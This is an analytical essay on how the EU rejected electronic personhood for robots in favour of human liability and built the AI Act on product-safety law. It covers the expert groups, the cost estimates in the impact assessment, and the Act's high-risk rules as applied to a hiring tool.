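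Wagner allows for one exception in accident law. Suppose the elderly woman had bought the care robot from one company and its cooking software from another, and had then changed the safety settings herself. Her neighbour could hardly be expected to work out which of them caused the fire. If the robot were a legal person with compulsory insurance, he could bring a single claim, and the insurer would have to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is an advantage over ordinary liability, but it comes from the insurance rather than from legal personhood. People injured by cars in the EU can already claim directly from the insurer, even though cars are not legal persons.

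## How did the EU's expert groups replace personhood with human responsibility?

The Commission never took up the Parliament's idea of electronic persons. It replied to the resolution on 16 May 2017, three months after the vote. On liability, it pointed to reviews of the Product Liability Directive and the Machinery Directive, which sets safety requirements for machines, including robots. It also declined to set up a European agency for robotics and AI. The Parliament had wanted the agency to give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, according to Parltrack.

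Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had told the European Parliament much the same the day before it voted. He named several laws that already applied to robots or soon would, including draft rules on medical devices and drones. He said the Commission had begun consulting on liability for autonomous systems a month earlier and was evaluating the Product Liability Directive with new technologies in mind. He accepted that it can be very hard to work out who is liable when a complex digital product fails. But he spoke of adjusting existing law where necessary, and the published summary of his speech contains nothing about a new legal status.

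Over the next two and a half years, the Commission took advice from a standing committee on ethics, a large group on AI in general, and a group of liability experts. None recommended creating electronic persons. The ethics committee held that only humans can be responsible. The liability experts held that the law could make existing people and companies pay for harm, and that this was a better answer to the problem the Parliament had raised.

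### The ethicists' argument

In its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (9 March 2018), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing committee, thought it "somewhat of a misnomer" to call machines autonomous. In philosophy, autonomy means the capacity of human beings to choose their own norms and goals, and no machine has that capacity. The group concluded that a machine can't have the moral standing of a human being, and that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto a machine.

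The group did not discuss electronic persons. It cited Delvaux's report in a footnote, but only as a call for measures such as an ethical framework for robots. Its conclusion still seems to rule out electronic persons, because the group defined moral responsibility broadly enough to include liability for damage, which an electronic person would bear.

This is not a very strong argument against the Parliament's proposal. The Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as purely technological, so it could agree that robots lack autonomy in the philosophical sense. A company also owes compensation, although it has self-awareness and sets moral standards for itself only through the people who run it. Even if robots cannot be morally responsible, concluding that they should not be liable requires a further reason, such as the worry that a liable robot would shield the humans behind it.

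The group was more helpful on the risks of holding humans responsible. It asked whether people might become "moral 'crumple zones'", put into a system just to absorb the liability. For example, a nurse might nominally supervise ten care robots but have no time to follow what any of them is doing. If one of them dropped a patient, she could easily be blamed, even though it is hard to see what she could have done. The group noted a broad consensus that moral responsibility requires "meaningful human control", an idea that came from the debate on autonomous weapons. It also asked governments to clarify who is liable when these systems go wrong, but did not propose an answer itself.

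### The strategy of April 2018

On the day of the ethics statement, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for two expert groups. The group on AI would build on the statement to draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year. The group on liability would help to analyse the challenges for "the existing liability framework", a phrase that hardly suggests a new kind of legal person, though it does not rule one out.

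The European Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April. Much of it concerns investment. Its short section on law described the EU's high standards of safety and product liability as something to build on, and promised ethics guidelines. TU Delft's *EU Communication on AI* reports that the Commission also promised guidance on the existing product liability rules. As Pagallo observed, the Commission did not mention electronic persons. It wrote that AI, "like every technology or tool", can serve good or malicious ends, whereas the Parliament had argued that a robot becomes less of a simple tool as it becomes more autonomous.

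*Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), a European Commission staff paper published with the strategy, sets out the thinking on liability. It summarises the 2017 resolution as a call for updated civil liability rules, with no mention of electronic persons in the summary. Its long list of questions for the liability experts covers matters such as insurance, the burden of proof and cyberattacks, but not legal status for robots.

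The staff wrote that AI cannot "be assimilated to humans or animals", but the rules on animals interested them because animals, like AI, can act in ways their owners don't predict. They also looked at rules in some countries that let the owner of a collapsed building avoid liability by showing that he maintained it with reasonable care. By analogy, a robot's owner could avoid liability by following the manufacturer's instructions and installing the updates. But if the robot caused damage anyway, the victim would get nothing from the owner.

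The Parliament had the same worry about autonomy, and here it led the staff's discussion towards strict liability. The usual justification for strict liability is that whoever creates a risk for their own benefit should pay for the harm it causes, even if they could not have prevented it. The staff also raised compulsory insurance as a possibility, as for cars. The insurer would pay the victim and then use its expertise to decide whether to pursue the manufacturer. The staff did not commit the Commission to either idea.

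They were more confident about the 1985 directive. They reported that nobody at EU level contested the strict liability of producers, and their evaluation had found that the directive still worked "to some extent". The open questions included whether software counts as a product and whether a producer should be liable for a product whose features it no longer controls. The Commission was asking these questions about amending a product law before either new expert group had met.

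### The High-Level Expert Group

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, as chair. By most counts, nearly half of the members came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Zalando. Most of the others were academics, and a smaller number represented civil society, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. Raja Chatila, who had signed the open letter against electronic persons, was a member.

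The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, on its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, but the guidelines deal only with the last two. They contain seven requirements:

| Requirement | What it might mean for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A carer can see what the robot is doing and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | The robot turns the hob off if its software crashes |
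| Privacy and data governance | The company protects what the robot records in the woman's home |
| Transparency | Someone can find out why the robot left the hob on |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The robot understands users with unfamiliar accents or disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The company considers whether its customers will see fewer people |
| Accountability | An auditor can examine the robot, and a victim can obtain redress |

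The guidelines place duties on people and organisations. Developers should build the requirements into their systems, and those who deploy a system should make sure that it meets them. The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer in a similar way. The guidelines were voluntary, however, so a company faced no penalty for ignoring them. The European Commission welcomed them the same day in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

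In its Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, the group urged policymakers not to give legal personality to AI systems or robots. It thought the status was inconsistent with the principle of human agency, accountability and responsibility, and it saw "a significant moral hazard". A moral hazard arises when people can take risks at somebody else's expense, so this is the objection that electronic persons would shield manufacturers from liability. The group did not develop either point. The first nearly assumes its conclusion, since the question was whether a human must always be held responsible for the harm. The second is a good objection, but only to a law that would let manufacturers escape liability.

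The group's recommendations on regulation probably mattered more. It proposed that the kind and strength of any rules should depend on the risk an AI system creates, including harm to society as well as to individuals. It wanted legislators to distinguish classes of risk, respond more strongly where harm is more likely or more serious, and take a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. It also warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

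Under this risk-based approach, the rules depend on what a system does and whom it could hurt, so lawmakers no longer need to decide how autonomous it is. The Parliament had reserved electronic personhood for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots", so someone would have had to decide which robots qualified. Under a risk-based law, a simple program that rejects job applicants may need strict rules, while a lawnmower that learns its own way around the garden may need very few.

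### Metzinger and the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was its best-known critic. On the day the guidelines came out, he published an article in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that called them "ethics washing", meaning that companies use a debate about ethics to look responsible and delay binding law.

His main evidence was how the group handled the "red lines", a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at Zalando, to draw up the list, and they worked on it for months. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä then asked him whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many members from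 industry, along with others who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The group deleted three of the items and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns".

Metzinger also objected that, by his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He thought the idea of trustworthy AI was a marketing story, because only people can be trustworthy. In this he agreed with the 2018 ethics statement that moral language applies only to humans.

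This is one participant's account of private meetings, but the published texts support part of it. The final guidelines discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as concerns but do not call for a ban on either. In the public draft of December 2018, the group had admitted that its members disagreed about how serious these concerns were. The texts don't show who pushed for the changes. Industry held nearly half the seats, which gave it a good deal of influence but not a majority, and by Metzinger's own account, some members from outside industry wanted the changes too. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped write the red lines.

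There are reasonable replies to the charge that the guidelines were watered down to delay regulation. The Commission had asked for guidelines that reflected a wide consultation, and wanted the group to help it build a "broad and diverse community of stakeholders". A group like that will water down its text because many people have to agree on it. The guidelines also state that they are not a substitute for regulation and do not aim to discourage it, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to delay. Metzinger himself conceded that, for all their faults, they were the best available in the world.

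The strongest evidence against Metzinger's complaint came two months later, when the same group's June recommendations called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring, so at least one red line survived. Metzinger may still have been right about the April guidelines, and his public complaint may even have helped bring back the idea of a ban, though that is speculation. The charge of delay is weaker, since the Commission proposed a binding law only two years after the guidelines.

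Neither Metzinger nor the members he criticised wanted robots to bear responsibility. They disagreed about how firmly the law should bind the humans.

### Why the liability experts rejected personhood

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies treated the question most carefully, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The Commission had split the group into two formations, one for the Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies. The new technologies formation wrote the report after ten meetings between June 2018 and May 2019, and published it on 21 November 2019, according to Inside Privacy. Its remit covered liability outside contracts but not safety rules.

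The experts accepted that a legislature could create a very limited legal person, in theory even one with only obligations and no rights. But to be of any use, it would need money, so it would also need the legal capacity to acquire property and some way of acting in transactions. Both would require new law.

Their example was a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car has too little money, its victims will seek compensation from the person who benefits from using it, and if the car has enough, its legal personality is "a mere formality".

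The experts added to the sceptics' case by arguing that, even when a technology is fully autonomous, one can generally trace the harm it causes to a risk that belongs to an existing person or company. Where one can't, they thought it better to write a new law aimed at existing people or companies than to invent a new kind of legal person. They mentioned that personhood might raise ethical issues, but their argument does not rely on any. They limited it to liability and to the present, and took no position on whether an AI could one day sit on a company's board.

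The argument depends on legislators writing the new laws. The experts thought that existing national rules gave victims "at least basic protection", but they found many gaps. In Italy, for instance, the special rules on traffic accidents applied only if a driver was involved, so they were poorly suited to driverless cars. Claims were even harder to prove when software learned or changed through updates. Unless these problems were fixed, a victim could get nothing even though a human could be liable.

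### Who should pay instead

The experts did not think one rule could cover everything from drones to smart kettles, so they proposed several.

An **operator** is the person who controls the risk of using a technology and benefits from its use. The experts wanted operators to be strictly liable for technologies that could typically cause significant harm in public places, such as drones, driverless cars and delivery robots. A car may have two operators: the owner, who decides where it goes, and the company that constantly updates its software and maps. The one with more control over the risk should be liable. As machines become more autonomous, this will more often be the company, so liability will shift from the owner to the company rather than to the machine. Because "control" is vague, the experts advised legislators to specify which operator is liable for each technology.

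**Producers** should be strictly liable for defects, including software defects. Their liability should continue after the sale for as long as they control the updates, and a missing safety update should also count as a defect. The experts also wanted to remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. They reasoned that a manufacturer that sells a machine that learns can expect unpredictable things to happen. This directly addresses the Parliament's worry about robots that learn from experience.

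The experts also proposed that a company which uses a machine in place of a human worker should be liable for the machine as it would be for the worker. A hospital, for example, would be liable even if its surgical robot malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen. Teubner had wanted to give software a limited legal status to achieve a similar result, and the experts showed that this status was unnecessary. They had more trouble deciding how badly a robot must perform before the company is liable. They suggested comparing the robot with a human at first, and with other available machines once machines are better than humans at preventing harm.

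The experts also proposed rules on proof. In general, the victim would still have to show what caused the harm. But if it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive to prove that a product was defective, the producer would have to prove that it was not. The burden of proving carelessness would shift in a similar way. Producers would also have to build in logs where these are useful and proportionate. If the log was missing, or the defendant refused to hand it over, the court would presume that it would have supported the victim, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The experts opposed logs where they would do more harm than good, as in a talking doll that would have to record children's conversations.

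One of these reversals connects liability to product safety. Suppose an internet-connected kettle breaks a legal rule on cybersecurity, and hackers get into the owner's home network in a way typical of such gaps. The kettle's producer would have to prove that the hackers came in through some other device. The experts also considered a presumption in favour of producers that followed the safety rules. They rejected it because the technology changes faster than the rules do, and they wanted producers to watch for new dangers themselves.

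The report kept insurance and compensation funds, two of the Parliament's six options, as supporting measures. The experts thought compulsory insurance made more sense when harm was more frequent or severe and the operator was less able to pay. A fund could help victims who had a valid claim but could not collect the money. The experts did not offer limited liability to those who contributed to a fund.

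### The care robot again

These proposals would have helped the neighbour whose house burned down, but he probably could not have relied on the strict liability of operators. The experts meant that rule for heavy or fast machines in places where they endanger the public, and they thought smart home appliances would not usually qualify.

He would do better against a care company that had sent the robot in place of a human carer. Leaving the hob on would be careless in a human, so the company would be liable for the robot wherever national law would have made it liable for the carer. He could also sue the manufacturer, which would remain responsible for what its software learned or failed to learn as long as it controlled the updates. If he could show that the robot caused the fire but could not afford engineers to analyse the software, a court could require the manufacturer to prove that the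 robot was safe. If a required log was missing, the court would presume what he needed the log to prove. Either defendant would owe him roughly the whole 250,000 euros, whereas the fund in the earlier example held only 100,000.

The report also addresses the case that Wagner thought might justify personhood, in which the robot and its cooking software came from different companies. If the two companies cooperated to provide a single "commercial and technological unit", and the neighbour could show that one part or the other caused the fire in a way that created liability, each company would owe him the full amount. They could then divide the cost between themselves. This would not help him if the companies weren't cooperating, for example if the woman had found the software on her own and installed it against the manufacturer's advice. In that case, Wagner's single insured robot would still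 make the neighbour's claim easier.

Bertolini and Episcopo's critical assessment of the report also objected that "emerging digital technologies" groups together applications that are too different from one another, and that the distinction between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. They may have had in mind cases like the care robot, which is a low-risk household appliance but could still start a fire that destroys a neighbour's house.

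The European Commission drew on the expert groups' work for a report on safety and liability, which it published with its White Paper on AI in February 2020. It had promised the report for mid-2019.

### Did the open letter change the Commission's course?

The Commission published a strategy that did not include electronic personhood twenty days after the open letter of 5 April 2018, and two of its expert groups rejected the idea in 2019. The letter may have influenced these decisions, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it did.

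The earlier record makes this unlikely. The Commission's staff traced its work on liability for new technologies back to 2015. The consultation of January 2017, Moedas's speech in February, the reply in May, and the call for liability experts in March 2018 all came before the date on the letter. In each, the Commission started from existing law and asked whether it needed adjusting. None of these documents shows the Commission planning to create electronic persons, so it may have had no such plan before the letter.

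Others shared the signatories' opposition to electronic personhood. Kaja Kallas, who wrote the Industry Committee's opinion, told the Parliament before the vote that people could not be active and empowered users if the law shifted all the responsibility "onto robots or manufacturers". She opposed strict liability for the same reason. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops of the EU, objected to electronic persons when the Commission consulted on the Product Liability Directive. According to The Robot Report, the manufacturers' association EUnited Robotics called the status unnecessary. The association did not expect the next ten to fifteen years to bring to market robots so autonomous that no human or company could be accountable for them. It also disliked compulsory insurance and compensation funds because of their cost and bureaucracy. It therefore seems unlikely that industry as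 a whole was lobbying for electronic persons.

Judging by the reply to the letter that Hansens reported, even Delvaux was not pressing for the idea by then. In October 2020 the Parliament itself accepted that legal personality for AI was unnecessary.

The letter had some influence. The liability experts cited it only in a footnote, to show that the Parliament's proposal had been controversial. For their own reasoning they cited Pagallo, Wagner and other legal scholars. Chatila could have made the letter's case inside the High-Level Expert Group, but that doesn't establish who wrote the group's sentence on legal personality. The number of signatories and the press coverage probably also made it harder for any official to revive the idea of robot personhood. Only the Commission's internal drafts from the spring of 2018 could show whether anyone there wanted to.

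## Why did the Commission choose product-safety law?

By the end of 2019 the Commission had voluntary guidelines and expert advice to regulate AI according to risk. Ursula von der Leyen, who became its president that December, had also promised legislation on the ethics of AI within her first 100 days. No bill was ready in time. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published on 19 February, set out options for one and invited comments.

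The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) opens with a comparison to physical products. The Commission wrote that people would adopt AI only if they could trust it, and that Europe was well placed to offer trustworthy AI because it already built safe planes, cars and medical equipment. The same day, it published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Officials drew on an evaluation of the Machinery Directive for the section on safety and an evaluation of the Product Liability Directive for the section on liability. They found gaps in product-safety law and gave priority to reviewing the existing laws on machinery, radio equipment and general consumer products.

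More than 1,200 people and organisations answered the consultation, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). About 43% wanted new requirements only for high-risk AI, and 31% had doubts about that limit. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. Respondents agreed more on enforcement, with 62% wanting checks both before and after a system goes on sale. Clear rules on liability and safety were very important to 72%, a larger share than for any of the technical requirements. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

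The Commission went beyond guidelines mainly because nobody could enforce them. Customers would also have to study each company's promises to know how far to trust them. The Commission feared a backlash against AI as well. In June 2020, after claims that facial recognition was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. But this example also counts against the need for a law, because the companies acted without one requiring them to.

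### The options

Before the Commission proposes a major law, it compares the alternatives in an impact assessment, and an internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews the draft assessment. The board gave an earlier draft of the AI assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. It received a new draft on 23 February 2021 and let the Commission go ahead, provided it took the board's recommendations into account (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The Commission published its proposal on 21 April. It had already suggested binding rules for high-risk AI in the White Paper, so the assessment probably served in part to defend a choice the Commission had more or less made.

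The costs below are the Commission's maximum estimates for companies supplying AI in the EU in 2025:

| Option | What it would do | Cost of meeting the rules | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | None |
| 2 | Regulate particular sectors or uses one at a time | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Set binding rules for high-risk AI in a single law | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
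| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 | As option 3, or up to €3 billion with the voluntary part | Slightly above €100 million |
| 4 | Set binding rules for all AI in a single law | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk AI systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest (option 3+ in its impact assessment). It thought a voluntary label would miss some of the systems that most needed checking, and that binding requirements for all AI systems (option 4) would put the same burden on harmless software as on software that screens job applicants.

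Option 2, which would have set AI rules sector by sector, was a more serious alternative because the EU already regulated many products that way. The Commission accepted that it would be proportionate and cost-effective. But each law might define AI differently, a company whose system fell under several laws would face conflicting duties, and the whole process could take a very long time. Some uses would also have no new rules until problems emerged.

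The Commission then had to decide which systems were high-risk. It admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It started from a list of 132 uses in a draft international standard, added others, and applied criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether the people affected could opt out. It dropped the White Paper's idea of selecting whole sectors first, because even courts use AI for harmless jobs like managing documents. It also decided against letting each provider assess its own risk class. Self-assessment might have caught dangers the list missed, but companies would not have known in advance whether the law applied to them.

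Within option 3, the Commission considered using product-style checks only for AI that could injure people. For AI that threatened fundamental rights, providers would have had to supply documentation and information, and the organisations using the system would have had to manage most of the risk. The Commission rejected this in one short paragraph, although the choice greatly affected the form of the law. It argued that the organisations using AI already had duties under fundamental rights law, whereas providers often had none. That is a good reason to regulate providers, but it doesn't show that they should follow the same procedure as lift manufacturers.

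The Commission also rejected a separate assessment of each system's effect on fundamental rights, because users would usually have to assess its effect on data protection anyway. Parliament and the Council later disagreed, and Oxford Law Blogs notes that the final Act requires a narrow class of users to carry out such an assessment.

### How good were the cost estimates?

The European Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and that meeting the rules on data, documentation and information would cost up to €10,780 per system. Because companies already do some of this work, the Commission reduced the compliance figure to €6,000–€7,000, which it described as 4–5% of the development cost (it is closer to 4%). It applied that percentage to a high forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, which gives about €3 billion if the rules covered all AI. It then assumed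 that only 5–15% of systems would be high-risk.

That last step reduces the estimated cost by at least 85%, and it was largely a guess. The Commission wrote that it could not estimate the costs precisely because the legislator had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. If the true high-risk share were 30%, the rules would cost about €900 million.

A supporting study the Commission published the same day gave a much higher figure, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021). The two figures probably come from the same data. The Commission left out €10,733 for making a system accurate and robust, because a competent company does this anyway, and €7,764 a year for human oversight, because the user pays for it. Adding both to the original €10,780 gives €29,277, or 17% of €170,000.

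Leaving out the first item was fair for most companies. Leaving out the second, human oversight, is harder to justify, since the Commission itself wrote that it makes no economic difference whether the user or the developer bears a cost. With a year of human oversight included, a careful company's system would cost about 8% more.

Voss (2022), a German centre-right member of the Parliament, objected to another omission, the cost to companies that might have to build a quality management system (written procedures for designing and testing products) from scratch. Voss calculated that this would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, or about €400,000, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. But most such companies are far smaller. The Commission put their average value added at €174,000 a year, so few of them could afford €400,000, although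 a very small company would presumably need a simpler system. The Commission had assumed that companies facing outside checks already had quality management systems. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling recruitment software, which would check its own product but still need the system.

### From ethical requirements to articles

In its White Paper, the Commission reduced the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements to a shorter list. The impact assessment took five requirements from that list: data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The proposal made these five binding for high-risk systems, mostly in Articles 10 to 15.

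| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Where it appears in the 2021 proposal | What the Commission left to other laws or made voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 on human oversight; Article 5, which bans some manipulative AI | Political and commercial micro-targeting, left to other laws |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 on risk management; Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nothing substantial |
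| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data | Privacy, left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13 on information for users; Article 52 on chatbots and deepfakes | Telling people about automated decisions, left to data protection law |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for bias | Accessibility and diverse development teams, in voluntary codes under Article 69 |
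| Societal and environmental well-being | No binding article | Environmental sustainability, in voluntary codes under Article 69 |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 on documentation and logs | Redress for victims, left to data protection law and future liability rules |

The requirements that the Commission kept mostly describe things an engineer can build into a system and an inspector can check. It dropped the well-being requirement because it was too vague for a law and too hard to put into practice. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to standards. The environmental half would not have been especially hard to measure either. The EU already sets energy limits for fridges and could have set similar standards for the electricity that AI systems use.

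### What product law made possible

The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it needed another legal basis for a law protecting them. It could use Article 114, the internal-market power, because member states were starting to consider their own AI rules. The Commission relied on a judgment of 2 May 2006 in which the Court of Justice accepted that differing technical requirements can justify using Article 114. The court ruled the same day that this power did not cover the European Cooperative Society, a new form of company. A law setting requirements for AI products therefore had a much stronger legal basis than a law creating electronic persons would have had.

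The European Commission cited the Parliament's 2017 resolution in a footnote to support its use of Article 114, the treaty's internal market power. It added Article 16, the data protection power, for the limits on police facial recognition, which have little to do with the internal market.

Product law also came with institutions. Private bodies already wrote standards and checked products, national authorities inspected them, and an EU-wide system issued alerts about dangerous ones. The Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise the new law, with about 10 more at EU level. By comparison, it reported that national data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small countries and 150 to 250 in large ones. The Commission's estimate may well have been too low for a law that covers hiring, schools and policing.

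The Commission also assumed that a large set of standards would be ready within three or four years, in time for companies to use them when the rules began to apply. The standards were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

The last practical advantage was that the AI requirements could fit into existing sector laws. For example, if machinery law required an outside body to check a care robot, the software that stops the robot from crushing its user would be high-risk, and the same assessment would cover both the robot and its AI. If the law let the manufacturer do the check, the software would not be high-risk on this ground. For medical devices, the AI requirements would become part of the existing assessment of a device's risks and benefits. Cars and aircraft come under an older kind of safety law, so the Commission would take the AI requirements into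 account only when it next amended those rules.

Product law could also address the Parliament's earlier concern about machines that learn. The provider would describe in advance how its system might change, and the assessment would cover those changes. Any other substantial change would require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration had suggested something similar for medical software in 2019. The Commission listed autonomy, opacity and dependence on data among the features that make AI risky, but it did not treat autonomy as a reason to move responsibility away from people. It thought most robots without AI needed no new rules, because product law already covered them.

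### Habit, markets, rivals and industry

Legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the Act as a hybrid of the EU's traditions of product safety and fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) uses two ideas that may help explain how it came about. "Institutional path dependence" means that earlier choices shape later ones, because existing organisations and procedures are easier to reuse than to replace. The "regulatory lens" is the way a legal approach affects which problems regulators notice. For example, an inspector used to looking for faults in a product may miss harm that comes from how an office uses it. An earlier version, *The EU AI act* (Almada and Petit, 2023), described "a mismatch between means and ends". Almada and Petit apply path dependence and the regulatory lens to the difficulties that the Act creates, so using them to explain the Commission's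 choice extends their argument.

The record supports path dependence quite well as an explanation. From its 2017 reply to the Parliament onwards, the Commission kept returning to the Machinery Directive and the Product Liability Directive and reused their concepts and procedures. But habit alone can't explain why the Commission followed the product model, because the EU also had a recent data protection law with its own authorities. A better explanation is that data protection law mainly binds organisations that use personal data, and the Commission wanted to reach the companies that make AI.

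The evidence for the **regulatory lens** is weaker, because the Commission discussed discrimination and other harms to rights at length. Still, the Commission's quick rejection of a separate approach to fundamental rights suggests that the lens may have affected which remedies seemed natural.

The **market-building** explanation is that the Commission wanted a single EU market for AI and used safety law to get one. The Commission named the proper functioning of that market as the law's general objective, but this is weak evidence of its motives because any law under Article 114 needs such an objective. All the member states supported coordinated EU action in their responses to the White Paper, which is stronger evidence. Market-building explains why they wanted a common EU law, but not why it had to be a product-safety law.

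The Commission was clearly concerned about **competition with the US and China**. In the White Paper, it called for a common approach in the face of fierce global competition. A year later it reported that Europe had only a third as many AI companies per million employees as the US. It hoped that trustworthy AI "made in the EU" would become a world standard. It also treated China partly as a warning, citing the Chinese social credit system when it proposed banning social scoring, though it cited schemes in Denmark and the Netherlands too. Yet the same rivalry could justify having no new law. *How much will Artificial Intelligence Act cost Europe* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warned that the Act would be the world's most restrictive AI regulation and would impose significant costs on European businesses and consumers.

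Industry preference explains some of the details of the Commission's proposal better than it explains the legal form. Companies wanted the rules limited to high-risk AI, and they preferred checking their own systems to paying an outside body. They got the limit, and most providers of high-risk software outside existing product law could do their own checks. But the Commission had its own reason for allowing self-assessment, because few people yet knew how to audit AI. It also refused requests from more than 60 civil society organisations to ban predictive policing and some uses of AI in welfare and border control, though it accepted their request to ban social scoring. The impact assessment does not show companies asking for product law itself, although many of them already knew how to comply with it.

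### The case for the choice

The Commission's best argument is that some problems are much easier to fix before a system goes on sale. An employer who buys recruitment software usually can't retrain it, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the software scored women lower. The provider can test for this once, before thousands of employers use the product. The Commission accepted that some systems might become unprofitable if providers had to prevent discrimination, but thought the right to non-discrimination should come first.

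The Commission's other main argument was flexibility. The law would state aims, and standards bodies could update the technical details as AI changed. A provider could also follow one set of rules across the EU, which matters most to a small company without a legal department.

Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, also took a broadly favourable view of the proposal. Joanna Bryson had earlier argued against legal personality for robots, and Meeri Haataja had a commercial interest in the subject because she runs a company that sells AI governance tools. They noted that the proposal had already inspired some similar ones outside the EU, which shows that other governments found it useful as a model, though not that it would work.

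A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs defends the Act more modestly, as a way to coordinate regulators in 27 countries, and treats much of its language about rights as rhetoric. On this view, the Act should be judged like other product laws, by whether providers manage risks and authorities work together. That standard is reasonable but incomplete, because protecting fundamental rights was one of the Commission's stated aims.

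The same post points out that providers may leave a "residual risk" if they judge it acceptable. This is normal for a toy, where a standard can specify how large a detachable part must be. It is much less clear how much discrimination is acceptable in software that allocates welfare benefits. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety, so regulators will have to learn quickly. Kaminski and Selbst object that the Act treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes, and note that it contains no individual right of redress. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may care more about getting the decision reversed than about whether the software passed its assessment.

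The Commission wrote that only a combination of the AI Act and new liability rules could fully address the problems it had identified. It was still considering options for liability, including strict liability for the operators of some AI systems, possibly with compulsory insurance, as the Parliament had suggested for robots in 2017. It expected to propose the liability rules by early 2022.

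## How does the AI Act treat a high-risk system as a product?

When the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024, they kept the Commission's product model for high-risk systems but added several rules that do not come from product law. Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells software trained on ten years of hiring decisions to rank job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the software to choose warehouse staff. The software ranks one applicant 212th, and she hears nothing more. Under the Act, the start-up is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

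The high-risk rules do not apply to such a tool yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Is the tool high-risk?

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. It may also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Ranking job applicants, for example, comes under employment.

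Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it. The statistical method behind a high-risk system for ranking job applicants could also rank wines without being high-risk. If a supermarket bought software for planning shifts and used it to rank applicants instead, the supermarket would become the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties. The original maker would have to hand over documentation, explain the software's known failures and give access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its software into a high-risk system.

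A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III covers the use, if the system only does something minor, such as converting CVs into a common format. No authority checks the decision in advance, but the provider has to record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025, but the final amendments only shortened the registration form. Kaminski and Selbst call the exemption a significant potential loophole and point out that it gives companies a reason to add a human to the process, possibly just for show.

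The start-up can't use the exemption, which never covers systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their likely job performance is profiling.

### What the start-up has to do

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Article 8 requires the provider to meet the requirements in the other articles in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | Subject | What it means for the ranking tool |
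|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The start-up identifies foreseeable harms, including from misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Data | It checks that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and looks for bias, such as ten years of hiring mostly men |
| 11 | Technical documentation | It records how it built and tested the tool, so that an authority can check |
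| 12 | Logs | The tool automatically records what it does |
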